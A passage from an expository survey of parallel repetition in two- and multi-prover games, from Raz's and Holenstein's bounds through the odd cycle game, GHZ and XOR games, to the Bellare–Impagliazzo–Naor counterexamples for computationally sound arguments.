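The first requirement is that conditioning on the earlier wins barely changes the distribution of the questions in copy j, since otherwise the real x and y would not fit the invented lists. Holenstein uses a lemma from Raz. For any event W with probability p, conditioning on W changes the distribution of each copy's question pair by some statistical distance, and the squares of these distances sum to at most log₂(1/p) over all k copies.

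Conditioning on W multiplies the probability of any list of questions by at most 1/p. The relative entropy between the new distribution and the old one is the average logarithm of this factor, so it is at most log₂(1/p). Because the verifier draws the copies independently, the relative entropies of the copies add up to at most that of the whole list. Each copy's relative entropy is at least the square of its statistical distance, which proves the lemma.

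With a million copies and an event that happens one time in a thousand, the squared distances add up to at most about 10. The average distance is then at most about 0.003, so the question pair in a typical copy has almost the same distribution as before conditioning. Only conditioning on a very rare event can noticeably change every copy. For example, if conditioning on an event makes each of k independent fair coins land heads with probability at least 0.6, the event has probability at most 2^(−0.01k).

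In Feige's game, the question pair in copy 2 has exactly the same distribution after a win in copy 1 as before it. This isn't enough, however, because the provers can't reproduce how that pair relates to the questions in copy 1.

### How separated provers agree on the missing context

In Holenstein's proof, the provers first try to agree on a shared record of the imagined game. It contains:

- all the questions and answers in the m copies that they have won;
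- one question from every other copy except j, where a shared coin toss decides whether it is prover 1's question or prover 2's.

Once both provers hold the same record, each can complete its own list of questions privately. For example, if the record contains prover 2's question in copy 5, prover 1 can draw its own question for that copy from the right distribution without knowing anything else about prover 2's list. In every copy, at least one of the two questions is already fixed, so prover 1's missing questions are independent of prover 2's. The wins don't make them dependent either, because the record already contains the questions and answers that decided those wins.

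The provers still have to agree on the record, and they can't draw it without looking at x and y. Holenstein gives an example in which both questions in each copy contain the same random bit, and the provers use a strategy that wins the first copy exactly when the k bits have an even sum. If they win the first copy, the record must be consistent with the bit in copy j. Both provers know this bit, so each can take it into account.

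In general, the right distribution for the record depends on both x and y, but each prover knows only one of them. We can apply the lemma about barely changed questions again, this time taking the record into account. It shows that for a typical copy j, the record reveals almost nothing about x to someone who already knows y, so the record's distribution given both questions is close to its distribution given y alone. By symmetry, it is also close to the distribution given x alone. Each prover can therefore compute a nearly correct distribution from its own question, but the two provers' distributions may differ slightly.

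The provers now have to sample the same record from these two distributions. If they sampled independently, their records would almost never match, even if the distributions were identical. Instead, each prover plots its distribution as a bar chart on a sheet of the same size, and shared randomness gives both the same endless sequence of random points on the sheet. Each prover finds the first point that lands inside one of its own bars and takes that bar's record.

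Suppose there are four possible records. Prover 1 gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and prover 2 gives them 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. The statistical distance is 0.1. If the provers drew separately, their records would match only 27% of the time. With the shared points, they agree whenever the first point that lands in either chart lands in both. The overlap of the charts has area 0.9 and their union has area 1.1, so this happens about 82% of the time. In general, if the distance is d, the provers disagree with probability at most 2d.

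Holenstein notes that others already knew this method under the name consistent sampling. It replaces a large part of Raz's original proof and is the main reason c drops from 32 to 3. For a game of value 1/2, ε³² is about one in four billion, while ε³ is one in eight.

### Where the answer length enters

The record has to include the answers in the m copies that the provers have won. Without them, the condition that the provers won would still link prover 1's list to prover 2's. But a prover's answer in copy 1 may depend on its questions in every copy, so fixing that answer can reveal something about the questions in copy j. Fixing the questions in the won copies does not, because the verifier drew them independently of the others.

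The lemma measures this cost. If the provers win the m copies with probability p, conditioning on those wins alone costs log₂(1/p). The m pairs of answers can take up to 2^(ms) different values, so fixing them as well adds up to ms. Holenstein concludes that some remaining copy j has a conditional winning probability of at most

v + 15 × √((ms + log₂(1/p)) / (k − m)).

Suppose that k is a million, each answer is one bit, and the provers have won ten copies, which happens with probability p = 1/1,024. Then ms is 20 and log₂(1/p) is 10, so the added term is about 0.08. If the game has value 1/2, there is at least one remaining copy that the provers win with probability at most 0.58, given that they won those ten.

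### Holenstein's constants and a worked example

To prove the theorem from this claim, we start with no chosen copies and repeatedly add the hardest remaining one. While the added term stays below (1 − v)/2, each choice multiplies the provers' chance of having won every chosen copy by at most (1 + v)/2. If that chance is already below the target for the next step, the next step's bound holds automatically. Otherwise, log₂(1/p) is at most m + 1, so the added term grows mainly because the record contains more answers.

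The term reaches its limit when m is roughly k times (1 − v)²/s, divided by a large constant. The proof then stops and treats the provers as if they were certain to win all the other copies. This explains the third power in the result. Two factors of 1 − v come from the number of copies the proof can use, and one comes from how much each of them reduces the winning probability. For every game of value v, Holenstein obtains the bound

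(1 − (1 − v)³/6000)^(k/s).

If a game has value 1/2 and each prover answers with one bit, there are four possible pairs of answers, so s is 2 and the bound is (1 − 1/48,000)^(k/2). It drops to 1% at 442,092 copies. Under the product rule, seven copies would be enough, because 1/2⁷ is about 0.8%.

The larger number is enough for every game with this value and answer length, but it is a poor estimate of what any particular game needs. Fortnow's original game has value 1/2 and one-bit answers, and we saw that its error is at most (3/4)^k, so 17 copies bring it below 1%. Of the 442,092 copies, the proof uses only about 19 to reduce the error. Holenstein did not try to optimize the constant 6000 and says that a more careful analysis could improve it.

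Below 66,542 copies, the bound for this example is above 1/2, so it is weaker than simply noting that winning k copies can't be easier than winning one. For general games, however, *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (Suruga, 2026) still describes Holenstein's exponent as the best known.

The guarantee also survives a little communication between the provers. Suruga recalls the standard argument, in which the provers can exchange b bits after they receive their questions. Provers who can't communicate could use shared coins to guess those bits in advance, and they would be right with probability 1/2^b. The b bits can therefore raise the chance of winning by a factor of at most 2^b. In the worked example, the verifier can offset each exchanged bit with about 66,500 extra copies.

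### Faster decay in projection games

The bound improves considerably for projection games, in which the second prover's answer always leaves the first prover at most one winning answer. For example, a verifier might want to check whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a long list, where each condition involves three variables. It picks a condition at random, asks the second prover for the values of all three variables, and asks the first prover for the value of one of them. The provers win if the three values satisfy the condition and the provers agree on the shared variable.

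For projection games of value 1 − ε, Rao (2010), in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, proves that k copies have value at most

(1 − ε/2)^(Ω(εk)).

The bound no longer depends on the answer length. When ε is small, the number of copies needed grows like 1/ε² instead of s/ε³. Raz later found a projection game showing that the power of ε cannot be improved.

Rao's improvement comes from counting the answers more carefully. Once the record fixes enough of the questions, the provers' answers are independent of each other, but in a projection game they have to match. Suppose two people independently choose long strings and match with probability γ. The strings the first person chooses with probability below γ/100 contribute less than γ/100 to the chance of a match. There are at most 100/γ other strings, however long the strings are. The provers' wins must therefore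 rely on a small number of common answers, and how much fixing these answers weakens the bound depends on how often the provers win, not on the length of the answers.

Dinur and Steurer (2013), in *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition*, give an explicit bound for projection games by a different method. If one copy has value at most ρ, k copies have value at most (2√ρ/(1 + ρ))^(k/2). For a value of 1/2, this falls below 1% at 157 copies. Feige's agreement game is a projection game, because the provers must give identical answers, so we can compare the bounds with the number of copies that it actually needs:

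| Game | Copies for 1% error under the product rule | Copies known to be enough for this game | Copies required by the general bound | Copies required by the projection-game bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnow's original game | 7 | 17 | 442,092 | Does not apply |
| Feige's agreement game | 7 | 14 | 884,184 | 157 |

The general bound requires twice as many copies for Feige's game because each prover has four possible answers, which doubles s.

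Dinur and Steurer's bound for projection games also helps when the original game's value, ρ, is already small. They show that k copies have value at most (4ρ)^(k/4), so the bound falls faster with each copy when ρ is smaller. In Holenstein's bound, the base can't fall below 5999/6000, however small ρ is.

### Winning most of the copies

The theorem covers a verifier that requires the provers to win every copy. Rao proves a similar result for threshold verifiers that applies to all two-prover games. If one copy has value 1 − ε, the chance of winning more than a 1 − ε + δ fraction of the k copies falls exponentially in k for every fixed δ > 0. The exponent still depends on the answer length.

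To prove this, Rao imagines a verifier that checks a small random sample of the copies one at a time. Unless the results so far were very unlikely, the provers usually have little more than their single-game chance of winning the next copy. They are therefore unlikely to win an unusually large share of the sample, and the sample reflects their share of wins across all the copies.

Rao applies this result to experiments that test for quantum entanglement. In the CHSH game, each prover receives a random bit and replies with a bit, and they win if their answers differ exactly when both questions are 1. Ordinary provers win at most 75% of the time, while provers who share entangled particles can win about 85%. If the verifier runs many copies and requires the provers to win 80% of them, ordinary provers almost always fail and entangled provers almost always pass. Raz's theorem doesn't cover entangled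 provers, but Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, credits OpenAI with the first proof of exponential decay for all two-prover games with entangled provers.

### Why the theorem matters for hardness of approximation

Computer scientists use parallel repetition to prove that some problems are hard to solve even approximately. The PCP theorem implies that, given a projection game with short answers, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell whether its value is 1 or at most 0.9. Repeating the game widens this gap, because a value of 1 stays at 1, while a large enough fixed number of copies, k, brings a value of at most 0.9 below any chosen constant. A game with N question pairs becomes one with at most N^k, which a computer can write out in polynomial time when k is fixed, so telling a value of 1 from a tiny value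 is also NP-hard. Raz notes that some of the central results in the field start from this wider gap, including Håstad's optimal results for 3-SAT. The Set Cover problem is to cover all n elements with as few of the given sets as possible. Feige's result for it needed a number of copies that grew like log log n, which made the repeated game slightly larger than polynomial. Dinur and Steurer removed this obstacle by applying their bound to games whose value was already small, and proved that it is NP-hard to approximate the smallest cover to within a factor of (1 − α) ln n, for every α above 0.

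## How slow the fall can be, and games with three or more provers

Raz's theorem guarantees exponential decay for every two-prover game with value below 1, but at a much slower rate than the product rule. For many games, this is because the proofs are too weak to show the true rate. In other games, the provers' chance of winning every copy really does fall far more slowly than the value of one copy suggests. Nobody has proved exponential decay for all games with three or more provers.

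The table separates three easily confused questions about games with a fixed, finite set of answers and a value below 1.

| Question | Two provers | Three or more provers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the value tend to zero as copies are added? | Always | Always |
| Does it fall exponentially? | Always | Proved for some classes, open in general |
| Does it fall at roughly the rate that the value of one copy suggests? | Not always | Not always |

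"Roughly" in the last row allows for a constant factor. If one copy has value 1 − ε, the product rule lowers the value to about 37% after 1/ε copies. Feige's agreement game needs twice as many copies as the product rule predicts, which adds little work for the verifier. The added work is much greater if the required number of copies grows faster than 1/ε or depends on something other than ε, and both can happen.

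### Long answers can delay the fall

Feige and Verbitsky (2002), in *Error Reduction by Parallel Repetition*, proved that for any number of copies, there is a two-prover game of value at most 3/4 in which the provers can win all the copies at once with probability at least 1/8. No fixed number of copies is therefore enough to bring the error of every such game below 1/8, whereas under the product rule eight copies would be enough.

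This is consistent with Raz's theorem, because the value of each of these games still falls exponentially eventually. The games whose value takes more copies to fall have longer answers. By Holenstein's figures, if one answer from each prover takes s bits in total, the provers keep their 1/8 chance of winning for s/log s copies, up to a constant factor. Raz's theorem guarantees that a constant times s copies are enough to bring the chance below 1/8, so its dependence on answer length is nearly as small as it can be for games in general. Rao's bound for projection games doesn't depend on answer length at all, so the games of Feige and Verbitsky can't be projection games.

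### The odd cycle game

The value can also fall slowly when the answers are only one bit long. Several researchers had asked whether Raz's bound could be improved to (1 − ε)^(Ω(k/s)), replacing a higher power of ε with ε itself. This improvement, called a strong parallel repetition theorem, would match the product rule for games with short answers, up to a constant factor in the number of copies. Raz's *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* showed that no such theorem holds.

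The counterexample is a game about colouring a cycle, which is a ring of m points with a line between each point and the next. The provers claim they can colour the points with two colours so that neighbours always differ. This is impossible when m is odd, because the colours would have to alternate all the way round.

The verifier picks a random point x and sends it to prover 1. With probability 1/2 it sends prover 2 the same point, and otherwise it sends one of x's two neighbours at random. Each prover answers with a colour. They win if they give the same colour when they received the same point, or different colours when they received neighbours.

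The value of the game is 1 − 1/(2m). The provers can agree on a colouring that alternates everywhere except on one line. They lose only if the verifier picks the two ends of that line, which happens with probability 1/(2m), counting both orders. No strategy does better. If the provers colour some point differently from each other, they lose whenever both receive that point, which also happens with probability 1/(2m). If they use the same colouring, at least one line has two ends of the same colour, so they again lose with probability at least 1/(2m).

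### How the provers keep their losses together

In the game on a cycle of m = 1,001 points, one copy has value 1 − 1/2,002. The product rule would give 100 copies a value of about 0.951, a loss of 0.049. Raz's strategy wins all k copies with probability at least 1 − (1/m)·O(√k), so for 100 copies its loss is at most a constant times 10/1,001, or about 0.01 times that constant.

In each copy, the provers want to use the same colouring, with its bad line far from the points they are asked about. If each prover put the bad line directly opposite its own point (x for prover 1), the provers would choose different lines when the two points are neighbours, and their colourings would clash.

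Each prover therefore draws the bad line at random, with a preference for lines far from its own question. Raz makes the probability of a line that is i steps from the line opposite the question proportional to ((m + 1)/2 − i)². With 1,001 points, the opposite line is about 251,000 times as likely as a line that touches the question. Moving the question by one point shifts this distribution by only one step, so the two provers' distributions are almost the same. They can use shared random points, as in Holenstein's proof of Raz's theorem, to draw the same line with high probability.

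For k copies, each prover draws a list of k bad lines at once. If the two lists match and no bad line touches the question in its copy, the provers win every copy. If the lists differ, the provers usually lose many copies together. On average, they can't lose fewer copies than they would by playing each copy optimally on its own, but they are more likely to win every copy because their losses come together.

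The chance of a mismatch grows with √k rather than k. In *Rounding Parallel Repetitions of Unique Games*, Barak, Hardt and colleagues explain the difference with coins. Suppose one coin always lands heads and another lands tails with probability ε. A single tail identifies the second coin, so the statistical distance between k tosses of each is about kε when kε is small. If instead one coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε/2 and the other with probability 1/2 − ε/2, the distance for a single toss is again ε, but for k tosses it is only about √k·ε. This is because the expected numbers of heads differ by kε, while each count varies randomly by about √k.

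A fixed bad line is like the coin that sometimes lands tails, because one unlucky question is enough to lose. Raz's gradual distributions are like the two nearly fair coins. Few lines are strong evidence of which question they were drawn for, so the differences build up slowly over the list.

As k approaches m², √k/m approaches 1 and the guarantee becomes trivial. The provers can then split the copies into blocks, each a small fraction of m² in size, and use the strategy on each block separately, winning with probability at least (1 − 1/(4m²))^(O(k)). Since ε is 1/(2m), the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε² copies, whereas a strong parallel repetition theorem would have required only on the order of 1/ε. Feige, Kindler and O'Donnell had already proved that, for k below m², no strategy improves on the loss of Raz's by more than logarithmic factors.

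Rao's bound for projection games has the best possible exponent on ε, which is 2, because the odd cycle game is a projection game. For general two-prover games, the best possible exponent is at least 2, and Holenstein's theorem shows that it is at most 3.

The result also ruled out a plan for proving the unique games conjecture. In a unique game, for any pair of questions, each answer from one prover leaves the other exactly one winning answer. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to tell unique games of value close to 1 from those of value close to 0. A strong parallel repetition theorem would have made the conjecture equivalent to a statement about Max-Cut, which researchers could then have tried to prove instead. Max-Cut is the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. Raz notes that a bound with any power of ε smaller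 than 2 would have been enough for the equivalence, but the odd cycle game rules that out too.

Raz's strategy also has a use in geometry. Suppose we want a shape of volume 1 with a small surface area that fills n-dimensional space when we place a copy at every whole-number shift. A cube fills the space, but its surface area is 2n. Feige, Kindler and O'Donnell had linked this problem to the odd cycle game. Kindler, O'Donnell, Rao and Wigderson then extended Raz's strategy to construct a shape whose surface area is of order √n, similar to that of a ball.

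### Where the slow decay comes from

Barak and colleagues traced the slow decay in unique games to a gap between a game's value and its semidefinite value. To define the semidefinite value of a game with one-bit answers, we have each prover assign every question an arrow of length 1 instead of a bit. A pair of questions scores (1 + cos θ)/2 if the answers should agree and (1 − cos θ)/2 if they should differ, where θ is the angle between the two arrows. The semidefinite value is the highest possible average score.

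Ordinary strategies are the special case in which every arrow points in one of two opposite directions, so the semidefinite value is never below the value of the game. A computer can find the semidefinite value efficiently, and one can show, following an approach of Feige and Lovász, that it obeys the product rule exactly. If a game's value equals its semidefinite value, the game's value also obeys the product rule.

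In the odd cycle game the two values are far apart. An ordinary colouring has to put the whole error on one line, but arrows can spread it evenly. If the arrow turns by π − π/m from each point to the next, it returns to its starting direction after m steps, and neighbouring arrows are π/m away from being opposite. For small angles, the score lost is proportional to the square of this angle, so the average score falls short of 1 by about π²/(8m²). For 1,001 points, the shortfall is about 1.2 in a million, while the provers in the ordinary game lose once in 2,002 attempts.

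Barak and colleagues turn good arrows into good strategies for many copies. In XOR games, where the answers are bits and only their agreement or disagreement matters, a semidefinite value of at least 1 − δ gives the provers a strategy that wins k copies with probability at least 1 − 4√(kδ). With 1,001 points, the comparison is as follows:

| Copies | Value under the product rule | What the provers can achieve |
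|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.1% | at least 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 60.7% | at least 85.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | at least 55.6% |

With 100 copies, the guaranteed advantage is tiny. With 10,000 copies, the provers would succeed more than half the time, while a verifier who relied on the product rule would expect them to succeed less than 1% of the time.

Researchers have shown that for every unique game with semidefinite value 1 − δ, the value of k copies is (1 − δ)^k, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, once k exceeds 1/δ. The decay therefore follows the semidefinite value, and strong parallel repetition fails for exactly those unique games whose semidefinite value is far from their true value. It would have been most useful for those same games, because if the two values were always close, a computer could easily estimate the value of a game and there would be no hardness to prove.

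The CHSH game, which ordinary provers win 75% of the time, has a semidefinite value of about 0.854. Aaronson pointed out that they can win two copies with probability 10/16, compared with 9/16 if they play each copy independently. Over many copies, Barak and colleagues show that the provers can do as well as if they won each copy independently with probability 0.809.

### More than two provers: what holds for every game

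Adding provers is natural when a check involves more than two pieces of information, since the verifier can send each piece to a different prover. The other rules stay the same. If repetition reduces the soundness error of a two-prover game slowly, the same is true of a three-prover version in which the verifier ignores the third prover.

Verbitsky's 1996 proof that the value tends to zero works for any number of provers. Suppose a game has q possible combinations of questions, all equally likely and each labelled with a different letter. The verifier's choice for k copies is a word of k letters. A combinatorial line is a set of q words that are identical in some positions. In every other position, the first word has the first letter, the second word has the second letter, and so on.

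The provers can't win every copy on all q words of a line. If they could, they would also win a single copy with certainty. Each prover would put the question it received into every changing position, fill in the fixed positions as agreed beforehand, and give the answer from one of the changing positions. So the set of words on which the provers win every copy contains no line. Furstenberg and Katznelson proved in 1991 that any set containing a fixed share of all words contains a line once the words are long enough (the density Hales–Jewett theorem). The provers' share of winning words therefore tends to zero as the words get longer.

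Holenstein's version of Fortnow's game, which has three equally likely combinations of questions, illustrates the argument. The nine possible words for two copies split into three lines according to their first letter. The provers must lose at least one word on each line, so they can win at most six of the nine, and their joint strategy wins six.

The argument gives an extremely weak bound on how fast the error falls. The iterated logarithm of a number is how many times we must take its logarithm to reach 1. In base 2, it is only 5 for a number with almost 20,000 digits. Verbitsky's bound is roughly one over a function that repeats this construction and grows even more slowly. Liu, Lovett and Mittal (2026) point out in *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness* that nobody has a better bound that covers all games, even for three provers.

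The difficulty arises partly because the argument ignores the answers. Mittal (2025), in *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics*, shows that the provers only have to avoid such forbidden patterns if they may choose from infinitely many answers. For example, there is a three-prover game in which one prover receives a 1 and the other two receive a 0, and its value for k copies is exactly the largest share of length-k words over a three-letter alphabet that contains no line. Feige and Verbitsky had already found the connection for lines, and Mittal extends it to other patterns and any number of provers.

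*Forbidden Subgraph Bounds for Parallel Repetition and the Density Hales-Jewett Theorem* (2016) cites a construction of large sets without lines, which comes from Polymath, an online collaboration of mathematicians. For three letters, these sets make up at least an exp(−O(√log k)) fraction of all words, which falls more slowly than any power of k. The equivalence means that the value of Mittal's game falls equally slowly, so exponential decay fails for three provers with unlimited answers. Any proof of exponential decay for ordinary three-prover games must therefore use the limit on answer length, as Raz's proof does for two provers.

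### Why the two-prover proof does not carry over

In Holenstein's proof, two provers agree on a record of an imagined larger game. The record includes one of the two questions from most copies, and each prover privately fills in its own missing questions. With three provers, the record has to contain two of the three questions from each copy, because otherwise two provers would have missing questions that might depend on each other.

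The provers also have to agree on the record when each knows only its own real question. *Multiplayer parallel repetition for expanding games* (Dinur, Harsha and colleagues, 2016) gives a condition under which they can. A game is connected if we can get from any possible combination of questions to any other by changing one prover's question at a time, passing only through possible combinations. Each change barely affects the distribution of the record, so in a connected game the distribution barely depends on the questions, and the provers can draw the record from shared coins. The paper proves exponential decay for all connected games, with any number of provers.

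This covers every two-prover game, because one that isn't connected splits into connected parts with no questions in common, so each prover can tell from its question which part it is in. With three provers, some games that aren't connected don't split this way.

Dinur and colleagues give the GHZ game as an example. The verifier picks one of the question triples (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) at random, and each of the three provers answers with a bit. They win if the sum of their answers is even for (0, 0, 0) or odd for any other triple. If one prover always answers 1 and the others always answer 0, they win three times out of four. They can't win on all four triples, because that would require the answers across the four triples to add up to an odd number. Each prover gets each question twice and gives the same answer both times, so the total is always even.

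Any two of the questions determine the third, so no question can change on its own. A record with two questions from each copy would also reveal the third, leaving the provers nothing to fill in. Dinur and colleagues suggested that such strong links between questions make this the hardest case of the general problem.

Another three-prover game shows that a proof that repetition lowers the value has to use more than the ban on communication. In the anti-correlation game, two provers chosen at random receive a 0 and have to answer with different bits, while the third receives a 1 and can answer anything. The value is 2/3, because three bits can't all differ. According to Mittal, Feige showed that three copies still have value 2/3. *Parallel Repetition For All 3-Player Games Over Binary Alphabet* (2022) proves that the value nevertheless falls exponentially as the number of copies grows.

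Suppose the provers may coordinate in any way that doesn't let them send messages, even one that no physical device could achieve. Holenstein proved that the best winning probability of two such provers still falls exponentially with the number of copies if it starts below 1. For three such provers, the best winning probability in the anti-correlation game is 2/3, and Holmgren and Yang showed that it stays at 2/3 however many copies the verifier adds.

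### Classes of games with better bounds

Holmgren and Raz (2020), in *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for the GHZ Game*, proved that the value of k parallel copies of the GHZ game falls at least as fast as some fixed power of 1/k. *Polynomial Bounds On Parallel Repetition For All 3-Player Games With Binary Inputs* (2022) proved a bound of this form for all three-prover games with one-bit questions, but the power can be very small. For one family of games with the questions of the anti-correlation game, the bound is k^(−1/2000), which only falls to one half at 2²⁰⁰⁰ copies. In 2023, Braverman, Khot and Minzer proved exponential decay for the GHZ game.

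Their proof relies on the rule about even and odd sums. Liu and colleagues allow any rule, as long as the possible question triples are those of the GHZ game. They show that if one copy has value below 1, then k copies have value at most exp(−k^c) for a fixed positive c and large enough k. This is slower than exponential decay if c is below 1, but much faster than any power of 1/k. They also prove a similar bound for threshold verifiers, so the chance of winning noticeably more than three quarters of the copies of the GHZ game falls at a similar rate.

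Liu and colleagues' proof replaces combinatorial lines with another forbidden pattern. Since the first two provers' question lists determine the third prover's, we can write each choice by the verifier as a pair of lists (x, y). Flipping the same set of entries in x, in y, in both or in neither gives four pairs. In every flipped copy, these pairs produce all four possible question triples, so the provers can't win that copy on all four. Liu and colleagues show that even after the provers have won some copies, the remaining questions look almost like random draws from such groups of four, unless those wins were extremely unlikely. Many of the remaining copies are therefore still hard to win.

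For other games, the known rate depends on how tightly the questions are linked. Bhangale and colleagues illustrate this with a random formula of d true-or-false variables. Each clause of the formula names three variables and is satisfied by all but one of the eight ways to set them. The verifier picks a random clause and asks each prover for the value of one variable in it. The provers win if their values satisfy the clause. When there are many more clauses than variables, the value of this game is close to 7/8. Adding clauses makes more combinations of questions possible, which links the questions more closely:

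| Condition | What it requires | Approximate number of clauses, with 1,000 variables | Proved decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | Changing one prover's question at a time can lead from any combination to any other | d² log d, or 7 million | Exponential |
| Playerwise connected | For each prover, such changes link all of its own questions | d^1.5 √(log d), or 83,000 | A fixed power of 1/k |
| Pairwise connected | For any two provers, the pairs of questions that can occur together link all their questions | d log d, or 7,000 | One over a repeated logarithm |

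The figures ignore constant factors. The last row is the new result of Bhangale and colleagues, which covers all three-prover games that are pairwise connected. Their method involves checking the questions for hidden arithmetic, a way to replace each prover's questions with numbers so that every possible combination adds up to zero. In the GHZ game, for example, the three question bits always have an even sum. If the questions contain no such arithmetic, functions that each depend on one prover's questions can be correlated only in simple, well-understood ways. The proof limits how the provers can coordinate by using recent inverse theorems, which infer the structure of functions from their correlation. For three provers, it is enough that no two of them have questions with hidden arithmetic, so the result also covers the GHZ game.

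Projection games have better bounds than we would expect from their questions alone. *Parallel Repetition of k-Player Projection Games* (2023) proves exponential decay for any number of provers by relating each of these games to a connected one.

### XOR games with any number of provers

In October 2026, Braverman and Minzer proved in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* that parallel repetition makes the value of every XOR game with value below 1 decay exponentially, for any number of provers and any distribution of questions. In an XOR game, the verifier adds the provers' answers and compares the total with a target that depends on the questions. The answers can be bits, as in the GHZ game, or remainders after division by another prime.

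The GHZ game shows why this is difficult. With answers written as 1 and −1, the product of the three answers must be −1 unless all three questions are 0. If each prover could answer i, the square root of −1, to every 1 it received, the product would always be right, because either two provers receive a 1 or none does. The rules don't allow i as an answer, but the existence of this solution rules out the most direct proof, which would bound the average of such products.

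Braverman and Minzer remove the illegal solutions by giving each prover a twin that receives the same question. When the answers are bits, the verifier also sends each original prover a random bit, then sends the twins either the same bits as their originals or all the opposite bits. The total of all the answers must equal the original target if the twins' bits were flipped, and zero otherwise. Any strategy for the original game also works here if each prover multiplies its original answer by the bit it received, because each pair of twins then contributes its original answer if the bits differ and nothing if they are the same. The new game is therefore at least as easy to win, so any upper bound on its value also applies to the original.

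In the new game, no answers can satisfy all the verifier's demands, even if illegal answers are allowed. For some list of question combinations, every prover's answers cancel in neighbouring pairs, but the targets do not cancel. Braverman and Minzer use this contradiction to prove a bound by applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality repeatedly. Each application compares two draws of the questions that agree for some of the provers, and it removes those provers from the calculation. Eventually only the targets remain. They still vary, so the average of the corresponding signs is below 1 in absolute value. Because the verifier draws the copies independently, the averages for separate copies multiply, and the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of copies.

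Braverman and Minzer report that ChatGPT 6 helped them find the relevant literature on quantum games, and that its solution to a related problem led them to a key lemma. They leave open whether this kind of proof could work for every parallel repetition theorem, including Raz's theorem for two provers.

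## Provers with limited computing power: the Bellare–Impagliazzo–Naor counterexamples

With two provers, enough parallel copies always reduce the error of a game that the provers can't win with certainty. There is no such guarantee with a single prover of limited computing power. In *Does Parallel Repetition Lower the Error in Computationally Sound Protocols?*, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor (1997) proved that the error of three-message protocols falls exponentially with the number of copies. They also showed how to construct, for any number of copies k, a four-message protocol whose error does not fall at all when k copies are run in parallel.

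### An assumption behind logins and human-or-machine tests

Researchers already knew that parallel repetition reduces soundness error in interactive proofs and, according to Bellare and colleagues, seem to have "taken for granted" that it also does so in arguments.

The question matters most in applications such as identification, where a user logs in by proving that they hold a secret key. The soundness error is the probability that an intruder without the key gets in. If an intruder can pass one run half the time, the system needs many runs, preferably in parallel.

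Parallel repetition also matters for tests that tell humans from machines. Naor, in *Verification of a human in the loop*, proposed that a web service ask its users to solve a problem that is easy for humans. The proposal only requires the best programs to fail on a non-negligible fraction of these problems, so a program might pass a single test quite often. Haitner describes a test that a program can pass with probability 1/36 by guessing, and notes that asking one question after another would take too long. A service that asks several questions at once relies on parallel repetition to keep programs out.

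According to *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, by Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, the designers of one such test, the CAPTCHA, proved that sequential repetition widens the gap between humans and programs, and referred readers to Bellare and colleagues for the more complicated parallel case. A CAPTCHA has only two messages, a challenge and a response, so the positive result covers it. But Impagliazzo and colleagues point out that this result only limits how often programs pass, and that requiring every answer to be right also causes many humans to fail.

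### The cheater for one copy has to be efficient too

To prove that repetition works for an argument, we would suppose that a polynomial-time cheater passes k copies too often. We would use it to build a cheater that passes one copy with probability above the soundness error, e, which is a contradiction. The new cheater also has to run in polynomial time, because e only bounds the success probability of polynomial-time provers. The proof for unlimited provers doesn't have this requirement.

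The natural way to build the new cheater is to have it talk to the real verifier in one copy and simulate the other k − 1 verifiers. It sends all the verifiers' messages to the k-copy cheater and forwards the reply for the real copy. If k = 20 and the k-copy cheater passes every copy once in a thousand attempts, this guarantees only that the new cheater passes the real copy at least that often, which doesn't contradict a soundness error of 1/2. The new cheater therefore has to choose the simulated verifiers' messages so that the k-copy cheater is likely to pass every copy.

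Haitner explains that it could compare the choices by continuing the conversation from each one many times with random messages and counting how often the k-copy cheater wins. This is easy with a public-coin verifier, because its future messages are fresh coin tosses. A private-coin verifier's future messages must fit the hidden coins behind the messages it has already sent. Finding suitable coins can be as hard as finding a random input that produces a given output of an arbitrary efficient function. Cryptography relies on functions for which nobody can do this quickly, and the counterexamples use encryption to create this difficulty.

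### Encryption that nobody can alter

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. To encrypt a bit b, the sender draws a random string r and computes the ciphertext Enc(b, r). The sender can later open the ciphertext by revealing b and r, but cannot open it to the other bit. Anyone can check the opening by recomputing Enc(b, r).

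The counterexamples need encryption that does more than keep the bit secret. In an early scheme by Goldwasser and Micali, the public key contains two numbers, N and y, and the ciphertext of a bit b is the remainder when y^b × r² is divided by N, where r is random. Multiplying a ciphertext by y turns an encryption of 0 into an encryption of 1, and vice versa, so someone can flip the encrypted bit without learning what it is.

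Non-malleable encryption prevents this. Nobody without the secret key can turn a ciphertext into a different ciphertext of a related message. The counterexamples use two consequences. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm receives the public key and an encryption B of a random bit b:

- It can't produce an encryption of the opposite bit, 1 − b, with probability noticeably above 1/2.
- It can't produce a second encryption of b, different from B, with probability noticeably above 1/2.

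The algorithm can always reach 1/2 by encrypting a bit of its own choice. "Noticeably" means by more than a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if it is smaller than one over every polynomial in the security parameter (the number that sets the length of the keys), once that parameter is large enough. The second property has to exclude B itself because anyone can copy a ciphertext unchanged.

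Bellare and colleagues show that their protocols can use any trapdoor permutation, a reversible scrambling that is easy to compute but hard to undo without a secret. The existence of such permutations is a standard assumption in public-key cryptography.

### The protocol DD2

Pietrzak and Wikström (2012), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, spell out the name of this family of protocols as "Don't Do In k-Parallel". In DD2, the version for two copies, the prover claims to hold the secret key that matches a public key. The protocol has four messages:

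1. The verifier chooses a random bit b and a random string r, and sends the ciphertext B = Enc(b, r).
2. The prover sends a ciphertext C.
3. The verifier opens B by sending b and r.
4. The prover opens C by sending a bit c and a string s.

The verifier accepts if C = Enc(c, s) and c differs from b.

An honest prover decrypts B with the secret key, encrypts the opposite bit and later opens the new ciphertext. This prover always passes, so completeness is 1.

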